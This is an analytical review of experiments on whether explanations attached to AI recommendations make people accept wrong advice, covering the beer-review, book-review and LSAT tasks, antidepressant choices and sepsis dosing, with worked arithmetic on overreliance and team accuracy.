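# When AI Explanations Lead People to Accept Wrong Answers: The Experiments and What They Imply for Testing Checkability

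## How explanations were meant to help, and how to tell whether they do

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer or action, called its recommendation, and a person makes the final decision to accept or reject it. A doctor planning a patient's care might see a prediction that the patient will soon be back in hospital, and a judge deciding on bail might see an estimate of whether the defendant will reoffend. The usual reason for leaving the final decision to a person is that the AI makes mistakes and somebody should catch them. A recommendation alone is little help with this, because a wrong one looks just like a right one.

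Explanations, in the broad sense of anything that accompanies a recommendation to support it or account for it, were the proposed remedy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the hope that people would read the reasons, notice when they made no sense, and then doubt the recommendation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports the same intuition, that a person who sees a faulty explanation will look harder at the answer. This depends on wrong recommendations coming with visibly bad reasons. The verification cost, which is the effort of checking a recommendation compared with solving the task alone, must also be low enough for people to bother checking.

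Several experiments found that people who saw an explanation accepted the AI's recommendation more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and that their overall accuracy stayed the same or fell. In other experiments, explanations did help people catch errors. Explaining this difference requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

Four kinds of explanation account for most of the research:

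- Highlighted words mark the parts of a text that weighed most in the AI's answer, such as "watery" in a beer review that the AI classes as negative.
- Feature lists do this for structured data, so that a loan recommendation might come with the applicant's income, debts and payment history and the weight of each.
- Written arguments justify the answer in ordinary prose, often only a sentence or two, and either a person or a language model may write them.
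- Reasoning traces are the longer step-by-step text that a language model produces on the way to its answer.

### Four outcomes

When a question has only two possible answers, a person's final decision is right if they accept a correct recommendation or reject a wrong one, and wrong otherwise.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Right decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
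| Recommendation is wrong | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Right decision |

Two rates summarise the table. The acceptance of right recommendations is the share of correct recommendations that people follow, and overreliance is the share of wrong ones that they follow. Each rate has its own denominator, so if an AI makes four mistakes in sixteen cases and a person accepts three of them, overreliance is 75%, although only three of the sixteen decisions went wrong that way.

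Not everybody uses the word this way. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, lists three tests for excessive reliance. People rely too much if they accept recommendations more often than the AI is right, accept wrong recommendations more often than right ones, or switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. The tests can disagree badly. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its users accept 75% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. They pass the test that compares acceptance with the AI's accuracy, but they also accept three-quarters of its errors, which is visible in the plain rate of accepting wrong recommendations.

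Accepting a wrong recommendation doesn't by itself show that the AI caused the error, because the person may have been about to make the same mistake unaided. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer before showing the recommendation and then look at who changes their mind, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) did in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this design cannot measure reliance when the first answer already matches the AI's. People may also stick to their first answer, and in a lot of real work they don't decide anything before seeing the AI's output. The alternative is to assign people at random to see an explanation or not, and to compare overreliance between the groups. Both groups contain people who would have erred anyway, so the difference between them is the effect of the explanation.

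Explanations were supposed to improve discrimination, meaning how much more often people accept right recommendations than wrong ones. A simple measure is the gap between the two acceptance rates. Someone who accepts 80% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones has a gap of 40 points, and someone who decides by tossing a coin has a gap of zero. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person tells cases apart. The two can change independently, so a person can follow the AI much more often without telling cases apart any better.

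### What persuasion does to accuracy

Team accuracy is the accuracy of the final decisions that people make with the AI's help. For a task with two choices it follows directly from the table. Write p for the share of recommendations that are right. Then

team accuracy = p × (acceptance of right recommendations) + (1 − p) × (1 − overreliance).

The first term counts the right recommendations that people accepted, and the second counts the wrong ones they rejected. Now suppose an explanation does nothing except make people more agreeable, so that both acceptance rates rise by the same amount d. The first term grows by p × d and the second shrinks by (1 − p) × d. The net change is

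d × (2p − 1).

If d is 5 points and the AI is right 80% of the time, then in every 100 decisions people accept 4 more of the 80 right recommendations and 1 more of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 3 points, even though people are no better at spotting errors. Accuracy would not change if the AI were right half the time, and it would fall by 1 point if the AI were right 40% of the time.

So an explanation that merely persuades people to agree with the AI will look useful whenever the AI is usually right, as it is in most experiments and in any setting where people would want to deploy it. The 3-point gain is real, since more decisions are correct, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are. Accuracy counts every decision equally, yet four extra correct decisions may not make up for one extra wrong one if the wrong one is a dangerous prescription. The gain also depends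 on the AI staying accurate. If the AI meets a kind of case it handles badly, people who have become used to agreeing with it will make more mistakes.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove the general version of this. When people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, expected team accuracy rises linearly with the rate of acceptance. The slope is 2p − 1, where p is the AI's accuracy, and team accuracy reaches p when people accept everything. They also show that opposite behaviours can produce the same accuracy. In their hypothetical example, the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept half of its recommendations at random, which gives 50% accuracy. One intervention cuts acceptance to 30% and another raises it to 90%, and both raise accuracy to 60%. Under the first, people accept only right recommendations, while under the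 second they accept every wrong one and reject only right ones.

An experiment on used-car prices illustrates the arithmetic well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking price in a listing was reasonable or too high. Everyone saw a language model's recommendation, which was right in 75% of cases. Some people saw only that, others also got a written explanation, and a further group saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with an explanation. The rates below are calculated from the shares of each outcome that the paper reports.

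| What people saw | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Gap | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| Recommendation, separate assessments, explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Adding the explanation raised the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect recommendations by about 4 points each. At p = 0.75, the formula predicts a 2-point gain in accuracy, and the observed gain was 2.1. The version that showed the most on screen raised accuracy by 5.1 points, again with hardly any change in the gap between the two rates. The abstract fairly reports that explanations improved accuracy, but Mishra and colleagues add in the body of the paper that this result is not evidence that people could tell good recommendations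 from bad.

The data are thinnest for wrong recommendations, which matter most. Each person saw only about four of them, so each row of the table rests on some 240 such decisions. When Mishra and colleagues pooled all the groups with explanations and compared them with all those without, the rise in acceptance of right recommendations was statistically clear (69.9% to 74.6%). The drop in rejections of wrong ones, from 40.0% to 37.7%, could easily have been chance. The results are consistent with explanations simply making people more likely to accept any recommendation, but also with explanations making them slightly better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Any study with an accurate AI has this imbalance in its data, because a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes for people to catch or miss.

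### More than two choices

The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. A multiple-choice question with four options does not work like that. Someone who rejects a wrong option still has to find the correct one among the remaining three, and may not. The second term of the formula then needs another factor, c, for the share of those rejections that end in the right answer:

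team accuracy = p × (acceptance of right recommendations) + (1 − p) × (1 − overreliance) × c.

Persuasion looks even better when there are more than two options. If c, the chance that people choose correctly after rejecting a wrong answer, stays the same and both acceptance rates rise by d, accuracy changes by d × (p − (1 − p) × c). Suppose the AI is right half the time (p = 0.5) and people who reject its answer guess among the other three options, so that c is one third. A rise of 5 points in both rates then lifts accuracy by about 1.7 points, compared with no change when there are two options. The extra agreement does less harm because most people who rejected a wrong answer would have chosen another wrong one. People who know something about the subject will do better than guess, which makes the gain smaller. For such tasks, a study has to report how often people rejected a wrong recommendation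 and, separately, how often they then got the answer right.

### Compared with what

Two questions therefore need an answer in every experiment on explanations. Did acceptance of wrong recommendations rise? And compared with what?

The second question has caused a good deal of confusion. If a study compares people who see an AI's recommendation and explanation with people working alone, an accurate AI will make the results look good whatever the explanation contributes. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies that had found higher accuracy with explanations, and in every one the AI alone would have beaten the team. In a task on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the team 74.6%, and the AI 87.0%. In a task on predicting a person's income category, the figures were 65%, 73% and 75%. In settings like these, people can improve their accuracy simply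 by agreeing with the AI more often, so a rise in accuracy cannot show that anybody understood the explanation.

Comparing the team with the AI alone is a harder test. Researchers call a team's performance complementary when the team is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues show that in a two-choice task, the team beats the AI exactly when people reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. This is hard when the AI is accurate. If it is right 80% of the time and people reject a tenth of its right recommendations, they lose 8 decisions in every 100, so they must catch more than 8 of its 20 mistakes to beat it. The car buyers fell well short, with at best 66.9% accuracy against the AI's 75%. We also can't tell whether the AI improved on their own judgment, because nobody in the experiment priced cars without it.

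A person can also pass this test by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues consider someone who makes ten decisions with an AI that is right on seven of them, and who accepts seven of its recommendations at random. They calculate that this person, who cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, beats the AI about 18% of the time.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. To do that, a study needs a recommendation-only condition, in which a group sees the same recommendations on the same cases without reasons. Any difference in overreliance between that group and the one with explanations is then due to the explanations. In their experiment on product reviews and law-school questions, Bansal and colleagues made the test slightly stricter by also showing the recommendation-only group the AI's confidence score. A confidence score takes almost no effort to display and already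 gives people a cue about when to be suspicious, so an explanation is worth reading only if it adds something more.

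## Reviews and law-school questions: explanations against a confidence score

In the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which left it unclear where the gains in accuracy came from. In a second study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 60.4% of the time, the AI alone 86.3%, and people with the AI 74.0%. In a study of house prices, people's estimates were off by an average of $331,000 when they worked alone and $232,000 when they had a model's help, while the model's own estimates were off by $200,000.

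Blind agreement would produce this kind of result. If someone follows the AI on a random share of the reviews and decides alone on the rest, their expected accuracy lies that same share of the way from their own accuracy to the AI's. In the hotel study, a person who followed the AI on a random 53% of the reviews would score 74% on average, the same as the team. The participants may well have chosen more carefully when to follow the AI, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they did.

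The size of the gap was also a problem, because when an AI is far more accurate than the person it helps, the person would probably miss most of the questions the AI misses, which leaves few errors to catch. The researchers in the income-category study had noticed this and looked for a task with a smaller gap, but their model was still 10 points more accurate than people.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose their material so that people and the AI would be about equally accurate. They reasoned that if explanations could not help when the two were evenly matched, a benefit would be even harder to find when they were not.

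### Three tasks with an evenly matched AI

They recruited 1,626 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and ended up with roughly 100 in each comparison group. Some participants judged whether beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, others did the same with book reviews, and the rest answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require careful logic but no knowledge of the law.

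| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Possible answers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accuracy of people alone, in pilot studies | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Accuracy of the AI | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Wrong recommendations | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Average time per item | 16.6 seconds | 18.5 seconds | 57.4 seconds |

The recommendations came from real models, versions of the language model RoBERTa that the researchers trained further for each task. But the researchers chose the 50 reviews so that the AI's accuracy would be 84%. They also corrected the confidence scores on the reviews, because models of this type tend to report confidence that doesn't match how often they are right.

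Participants could see their running accuracy, so they could notice when following the AI had led to mistakes. They also had money at stake. On the reviews, each correct decision earned 5 cents, with a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so copying it could never earn the bonus. Someone who copied every recommendation would have earned $2.85 in total, compared with an average of $3.35.

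The payment scheme gave people much less incentive to check the AI's answers on the LSAT, even though this was the hardest task and the one where checking took the most effort. People received 30 cents for each right answer and bonuses for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy, and the AI's 65% accuracy was enough for the first two bonuses. A person who copied all 20 of the AI's answers would have made at least $6.65, slightly more than the $6.30 that the average participant earned for 16 minutes of work.

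### The forms of explanation

On each task, one group worked alone. A second group, the recommendation-only condition, saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. The other groups saw both of these plus an explanation in one of three forms.

The simplest form was a one-sided explanation, which argued only for the recommended answer. For the reviews it was a set of highlighted words, and for the LSAT questions it was a short written argument. A two-sided explanation added the case for a second answer. If the AI classed a review as positive, for example, the reader also saw the most negative words highlighted in another colour. The third form, which Bansal and colleagues called an adaptive explanation, showed only the case for the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was high, and both cases when it was low.

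The idea of switching came from a pilot study in which 150 people judged beer reviews. One-sided highlights seemed to raise acceptance of the AI's recommendations even when they were wrong. Two-sided highlights did this less, but they were less helpful when the AI was right. Switching was meant to combine the advantages of both by raising doubts only when the AI was likely to be wrong.

Pilot participants had also complained that some highlights made no sense, so the researchers varied who produced the explanations. The AI's own highlights came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word influenced a model's answer. One of the researchers also read the reviews and marked a short, convincing phrase for each side. For the LSAT questions, the researchers found no automatic method in 2020 that could write a reasonable argument, so they used the explanations in the book of practice questions,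 which covered only the correct answers. One of them shortened those explanations and wrote new arguments for the incorrect options, in the same tone and at a similar length. Language models can now write reasonable arguments, and an experiment from 2026 gave people such arguments on LSAT questions.

In the LSAT task, the arguments for wrong answers matched those for right answers in style and polish, so readers could not spot an error from clumsy writing. They had to find the flaw in the logic, which is most of the work of solving the question. The highlights on the reviews could also make wrong answers look plausible. In an informal check, the AI usually highlighted some plausible words even when it was wrong, although Bansal and colleagues had thought its highlights might look irrelevant or odd in those cases.

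### Overall accuracy

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, somewhat less often than in the pilot, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, which is complementary performance because it beat both people alone and the AI alone. People who also saw one-sided highlights reached 88%.

The confidence score alone was also enough for complementary performance on the other two tasks. Compared with people working alone, accuracy was 2.2% higher in relative terms on book reviews and 20.1% higher on the LSAT. Adding explanations produced no statistically significant improvement. The table gives the p-value of each comparison, which is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance if the two displays were equally good. Researchers usually count a value below .05 as significant.

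| Comparison of team accuracy | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation against confidence only | .24 | .22 | .64 |
| Switching explanation against confidence only | .31 | .28 | .87 |
| One-sided against two-sided explanation | .40 | .42 | .68 |

Better explanations did not change this. In the review groups that saw switching explanations, phrases a person had chosen did no better than the AI's highlights (p = .19 for beer and .43 for books).

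The beer-review experiment was precise enough to rule out a substantial gain in accuracy from one-sided highlights. The spread of individual scores implies a margin of error of about 1.5 points on the difference between the confidence-only group and the group with one-sided highlights. The highlights group scored about 1 point lower, so the data are consistent with anything from a gain of roughly half a point to a loss of more than 2 points.

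The AI made most of its mistakes on reviews where it was less confident, which helps explain why a confidence score alone was so hard to beat. It got 7 wrong of the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, and 1 wrong of the 25 on which it was most confident. The switching condition used the AI's median confidence, which separates these two halves, as its threshold. A person who accepted every recommendation above the threshold and decided alone on the rest would score 24 out of 25 on the confident half. If they were right on 82% of the other half, as people were on beer reviews overall, their total would be 89%. The confidence-only group also scored 89%, although few participants said that they followed so strict a rule.

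The AI made only one mistake in the confident half, so an explanation that helped people catch it would add at most 2 points. In the other half, an explanation could help only by showing people which 7 of the 25 recommendations were wrong.

### Did explanations make people accept wrong answers?

The paper's best-known claim, which Bansal and colleagues make in the abstract, is that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation "regardless of whether the AI is correct". They base this on the results for beer reviews and LSAT questions, where people who saw one-sided explanations were more accurate than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The pilot study had produced the same pattern, which also fits older psychology research showing that hearing a claim explained makes people more inclined to believe it, even when the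 explanation is wrong.

Team accuracy could easily stay flat despite such an effect. On the reviews, the AI was right on 42 items and wrong on 8, so a change in how often people accept right recommendations affects team accuracy more than five times as much as the same change for wrong ones. If one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right recommendations by 2 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by 10.5, a group of 100 people would make 84 more correct decisions out of 4,200 and 84 more errors out of 800. Team accuracy would not change, even though people accepted many more of the AI's mistakes. On the LSAT questions, with 13 right recommendations and 7 wrong ones, a 2-point rise in acceptance of right recommendations would offset a 3.7-point rise in acceptance of wrong ones.

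The comparison of overall accuracy could also have missed a harm even if no benefit offset it. A 5-point rise in overreliance on the reviews, with no change in the acceptance of right recommendations, would lower team accuracy by only 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

The claim therefore rests entirely on the breakdown by right and wrong recommendations, which is much weaker evidence than the headline suggests. One reason is that the researchers reported no statistical test of it. The four hypotheses they set out and tested for the main study were all about which display would give the highest overall accuracy. For the breakdown, they give only a chart with error bars and a description of the pattern.

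The number of wrong recommendations is also small. On beer reviews, a group of 100 people made 800 decisions about wrong recommendations, but every participant saw the same 8 reviews with wrong recommendations. Even if all 800 decisions were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be around 4 or 5 points. If the highlights on just one of those reviews led an extra 40% of people to accept the wrong recommendation, overreliance would rise by 5 points across the whole set. A different selection of reviews might therefore have given a different result.

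The book-review results contradict the claim. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people with one-sided highlights were 5% more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Because there were only two possible answers, higher accuracy here means less overreliance. The difference is no larger than the margin of error, so it may be chance. But the same is true of any difference of similar size on the beer reviews, and the researchers give no figures for those in the text.

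Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to rely on it less. One participant described ignoring the AI after it led them to two wrong answers, and 30% of the people in this task said they had mostly ignored it, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT. This is a reasonable guess, but it conflicts with the paper's description of book reviews as the task on which people and the AI found the same items hard, which would make the AI's mistakes difficult to see.

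The LSAT result is hard to interpret because the chart shows accuracy, not how often people accepted the AI's answers, and with four options accuracy can fall without acceptance rising. Lower accuracy on the 7 questions the AI got wrong could mean people accepted more wrong answers, or that they rejected just as many but were worse at finding the right one. A one-sided argument for one wrong option might well have either effect.

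The remaining pattern appeared in a pilot and in two of the three main tasks, but it reversed in the third and was not tested statistically. It is a good reason to look for increased overreliance in other experiments, but it does not establish that explanations persuade people equally well whatever the quality of the advice.

### Raising doubts when the AI is unsure

When the AI's confidence was below the threshold, people given switching explanations saw the case for a second answer and agreed with the AI less often than people given one-sided explanations. This was the aim, but accuracy did not improve significantly on any task.

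This was hard because the AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 low-confidence reviews and right on the other 18. A display that makes people more sceptical about all 25 will therefore cause more than twice as many mistakes as it prevents. Each extra point of general scepticism lowers accuracy on that half of the reviews by 0.44 points, by the same formula that makes general agreement look useful when the AI is accurate. To help, the second set of highlights had to raise doubts mainly about the 7 wrong recommendations, but a display triggered by low confidence appears in the same way for all 25.

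Bansal and colleagues suggest two other obstacles. The switching display gave no warning about the AI's high-confidence mistakes, which people have least reason to suspect. On the LSAT, a person who doubts the AI still has to solve the question, and the arguments may not have helped them do that. They conclude that explanations should be informative, not just convincing, and suggest that an AI might explain its doubts even when it agrees with the person.

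### What participants said they did

After the task, everyone who had worked with the AI answered an open question about how they had used its information. Two researchers sorted 409 of the answers into categories. According to Bansal and colleagues, 190 people (47%) had used the recommendation as a starting point and 102 (25%) had made up their own minds before checking it. Another 90 (22%) had mostly ignored the AI, and 23 (6%) had mostly followed it.

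If these accounts are accurate, most people looked at the AI's answer, read the text and then decided, and few followed the AI blindly. Any effect of explanations on overreliance must then have been on people who believed they were using their own judgment. Seeing an answer first can still pull a decision towards it, and the researchers suspect this happened with the reviews, where the recommendation was shown first. For the LSAT questions, they put everything from the AI in a separate panel to encourage people to try the question first, and more people than in the review task used the AI to check their answer afterwards.

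Based on participants' answers, Bansal and colleagues report that 17% of participants on the review tasks and 2% on the LSAT used the highlights to check the AI's reasoning. Those percentages look too high given their count of 17 such people in the entire sample, or 5%. The figures would be consistent if the 17% and 2% are shares of the 138 people who mentioned using the explanations at all. Either way, few people used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, which was supposed to be the reason for providing them. More people, 29, used the highlights to read the reviews faster.

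An open question like this probably undercounts the people who check the AI's reasoning, because some may do it now and then without thinking to mention it. The difference between the tasks still makes sense. Comparing a few coloured words with the beer review takes a moment, since the review is right there. Checking an argument about a logic question means working through the question, which takes a lot of effort, and an explanation does little to reduce it.

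More people commented on the confidence score. Ninety mentioned using it, and 24 of them described a cut-off, mostly between 80% and 100%, below which they would distrust the AI. People who also had an explanation were just as likely to mention the score, so the explanations don't seem to have displaced it.

People also liked the explanations more than their results justified. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw switching explanations with phrases chosen by a person said the AI's help had been useful, against 57% of those who saw only confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% on book reviews, and 63% and 45% on the LSAT, where a person had written the arguments. The researchers did not test these differences for significance. Even so, anyone relying on ratings would have recommended the explanations on all three tasks, although the accuracy results did not support that choice on any of them.

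### Too much agreement, or agreement in the wrong places

When people using an AI do worse than they could, they may be following it too often or on the wrong questions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates the losses from these two causes, and its reanalysis of the LSAT data changes the interpretation of the result.

The method uses only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, since otherwise there is nothing to choose between. It compares the participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers and always picks the answer more likely to be right. The most that teamwork could add is the difference between the ideal decision-maker's score and the score of whichever partner does better alone.

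A third score comes from an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, but may choose the best cases in which to do so. Any gap between the unconstrained ideal and this constrained one is the loss from following the AI at the wrong rate. Any gap between the constrained ideal and the real participants is the loss from poor discrimination, because they differ only in the cases where they follow the AI.

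In an invented example, the better partner alone scores 67%, the ideal decision-maker 87%, the constrained one 85%, and the participants 72%. Teamwork could have added 20 percentage points. The participants gained 5, missed 2 by following the AI too often or too rarely, and missed the other 13 by following it on the wrong questions.

In the real LSAT data, participants working with the AI did better than either the AI or a person alone in every group, but they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. They followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, even in the group that saw no explanations, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from poor discrimination between cases where they should follow the AI and cases where they should not. Explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from either over-following or poor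 discrimination.

This weakens the emphasis on blind trust. People relied on the AI too much with or without explanations, and persuading them to rely on it less would have helped them almost not at all. One reason too much reliance can do little harm is that on a question with four options, the person and the AI may give different wrong answers, and then it makes no difference which one the person follows. The participants lacked a way to tell which of the AI's answers they should accept.

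The same method shows why the earlier studies were a poor test. People working alone judged only 51.1% of the hotel reviews correctly, and the ideal decision-maker barely outscored the AI by itself, so even perfect use of people's judgment would have added very little. In that study, too, people made better decisions when given a number, the AI's accuracy, than when given an explanation in the form of highlighted words. The advantage came from being better at telling when to follow the AI, since the loss from following it at the wrong rate was similar in both groups.

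The LSAT participants never gave an answer before they saw the AI's, so the reanalysis has to draw each person's own answer from how people generally answered that question. Its main version also treats the experimental data as the complete truth about each question, so the ideal decision-maker always knows when one of the two answers is right. Nobody could know that in practice, and the assumption exaggerates both the possible gain and the loss from poor discrimination. A more cautious version, which gives the ideal decision-maker coarser information, led to the same conclusions. The reanalysis covers only the LSAT, on the grounds that the original study reached the same conclusions for all its tasks. That is true of overall accuracy, but it leaves out the book reviews, where people with explanations did better when the AI was wrong.

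## Clinicians choosing treatments: wrong advice with and without reasons

Bansal and colleagues did not test statistically whether explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations. A medical study from the same year came closer. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians in the United States to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Almost nine in ten of the clinicians were psychiatrists, and the median participant had ten years' experience prescribing these drugs.

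Doctors often find a suitable antidepressant by trial and error, and a third of patients are still not in remission after trying up to four, so a wrong recommendation is hard to spot. Clinicians have to rely on what they already know about the drugs, because a patient's history, unlike the text of a beer review, doesn't contain the answer.

### One wrong drug, presented four ways

Each clinician worked through 17 cases. Five came without advice, to measure unaided performance. The other twelve came with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves, making eight right and four wrong.

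Five academic specialists in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0), and the researchers used the most common rating. The right recommendations were drugs rated 1, and the wrong ones were drugs rated 0. For a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which treatment guidelines rank lower for such patients. A clinician's score on a case was the rating of the drug they chose, so an average of 0.357 doesn't mean they were right 35.7% of the time.

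The wrong recommendations looked as reliable as the right ones. Each appeared at the top of a list of five drugs, with a predicted 70% to 80% chance that the patient would stay on it for three months. The researchers labelled every recommendation as the work of a different model so that clinicians wouldn't form a general view of the AI's accuracy. But this also gave clinicians who noticed a mistake less reason to distrust later recommendations. The book reviewers in the previous study could see the AI fail and then rely on it less, which may have protected them.

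Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a feature list highlighting four aspects of the patient's history that contributed to the prediction, or with rules of thumb that two experts had compiled, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients who sleep badly.

The remaining recommendations came with a placebo explanation stating that "recommendations are based on patients' ICD-9 codes", the standard codes for recording diagnoses. This doesn't help a clinician judge whether a particular drug suits a particular patient. Jacobs and colleagues included it because an explanation might persuade people through its content or just by being there, and an empty one can persuade only by being there.

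| Average score (unaided: 0.357) | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Expert rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All forms together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Overall, clinicians scored about the same with recommendations (0.356) as on their own (0.357). Their scores were 0.027 higher than unaided when the recommendation was right and 0.058 lower when it was wrong, though only the loss was statistically significant. The gain and loss cancelled out because there were two right recommendations for every wrong one. A clinician who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667, so by the experts' standard the participants lost far more by not following good advice than by following bad advice.

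### What the tests compared

People usually cite this study for its finding that clinicians scored significantly lower when they received a wrong recommendation with a feature list than when they decided unaided (0.262 against 0.357, p = .004).

That comparison mixes the harm of the wrong recommendation with any harm from the explanation. Comparing wrong recommendations with and without an explanation isolates the explanation's effect. Scores were 0.262 with the feature lists and 0.298 without an explanation, and Jacobs and colleagues report no significant difference. The paper's confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.07 on that gap of 0.036, so the feature lists could have done anything from lowering scores by 0.10 to raising them by 0.03.

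Jacobs and colleagues also report a significant effect of explanation type among the wrong recommendations. But their test compared five groups: the unaided decisions and the four forms of wrong advice. All four forms lowered scores, so the test could have been significant even if they had lowered them equally.

The correction for multiple comparisons makes the feature lists look more distinctive than they are. Five groups form ten pairs, and the researchers' Bonferroni correction in effect multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Wrong advice without an explanation lowered scores by 0.059. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals gives a p-value of about .03 for this effect before the correction, and it was clearly not significant afterward. Wrong advice with a feature list lowered scores by 0.095, which remained significant. This difference in significance is only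 weak evidence that the two effects differ.

The scores for correct recommendations also don't support the idea that feature lists made clinicians more likely to agree with whatever was recommended. If they had, scores for correct recommendations should have been higher with feature lists than without any explanation, but they were nearly the same (0.397 and 0.394).

The figures in the right-hand column rest on little data. Each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation in each form, so each figure comes from at most about 220 decisions. The researchers used the same five patients for all of these decisions, changing their names and ages. They calculated that they had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on this scale, which is twice the gap between feature lists and no explanation.

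Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature lists did more damage than the expert rules because they contained less information and were easier to take in. The placebo result counts against this, since the placebo contained the least information of all and scored slightly higher on wrong recommendations (0.311) than no explanation. The result also gives no sign that the mere presence of a reason persuaded anyone. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a study of insulin dosing, used a harsher control in ten cases. The researchers shuffled the contributions in a feature list so that the reasons were wrong, and didn't tell the doctors. This is harsher than a placebo because doctors who read the reasons should object to a scrambled list, while a placebo contains nothing to object to.

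### Scores in place of acceptance

Jacobs and colleagues measured the quality of the drug clinicians chose, which is only an indirect measure of whether they accepted the recommendation. As on the LSAT questions, rejecting a wrong recommendation didn't guarantee a good choice, although the other four drugs on the screen were all reasonable.

One can try to estimate from the scores how often advice changed decisions. If wrong advice affected scores only by moving some clinicians from their own choice to the recommended drug, which scores zero, then it changed about 17% of decisions without an explanation and about 27% with a feature list. The same calculation for right recommendations gives only 4%. It's hard to believe that psychiatrists were four times as willing to switch to a bad drug as to a good one. More likely, the clinicians who followed the right recommendations were often those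 who would have chosen well anyway. Either way, the scores are a poor way to estimate which recommendations people followed.

The paper's main text breaks down acceptance rates by clinicians' familiarity with machine learning. Those with no familiarity chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, the highest rate of any group, and those who called themselves extremely familiar did so 5% of the time. More familiar clinicians tended to rate the advice as more helpful, even though they followed it less often.

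Clinicians' ratings were also a poor guide to how well the explanations worked. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians rated the feature lists most helpful on average (3.48 out of 5) but scored lowest with them, although the differences in ratings could easily be due to chance. Clinicians were also about equally confident in their choices whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

### Drug doses in intensive care

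*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared the same recommendation with and without an explanation, a comparison that Jacobs and colleagues' result leaves open. The study asked 86 intensive care doctors to set doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor chose how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give over the next hour.

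The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a real system trained on the records of 17,083 patients. After four practice cases, each doctor saw twelve patients across four displays: the patient's data alone, the data with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the data with the AI's doses, and the data with the AI's doses and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different displays, so the researchers could measure how far each display moved the dose from the one doctors chose without help.

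The AI's doses shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour when shown alone and 85 ml per hour when shown with an explanation. For the vasopressor, the shift was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Doctors took about as long over each patient with an explanation (83 seconds) as without one (79 seconds). Seeing other doctors' doses shifted fluid prescriptions by 70 ml per hour, which was not statistically significant. The researchers counted a difference in either direction as positive, so some shift would appear even between two groups of doctors with identical information.

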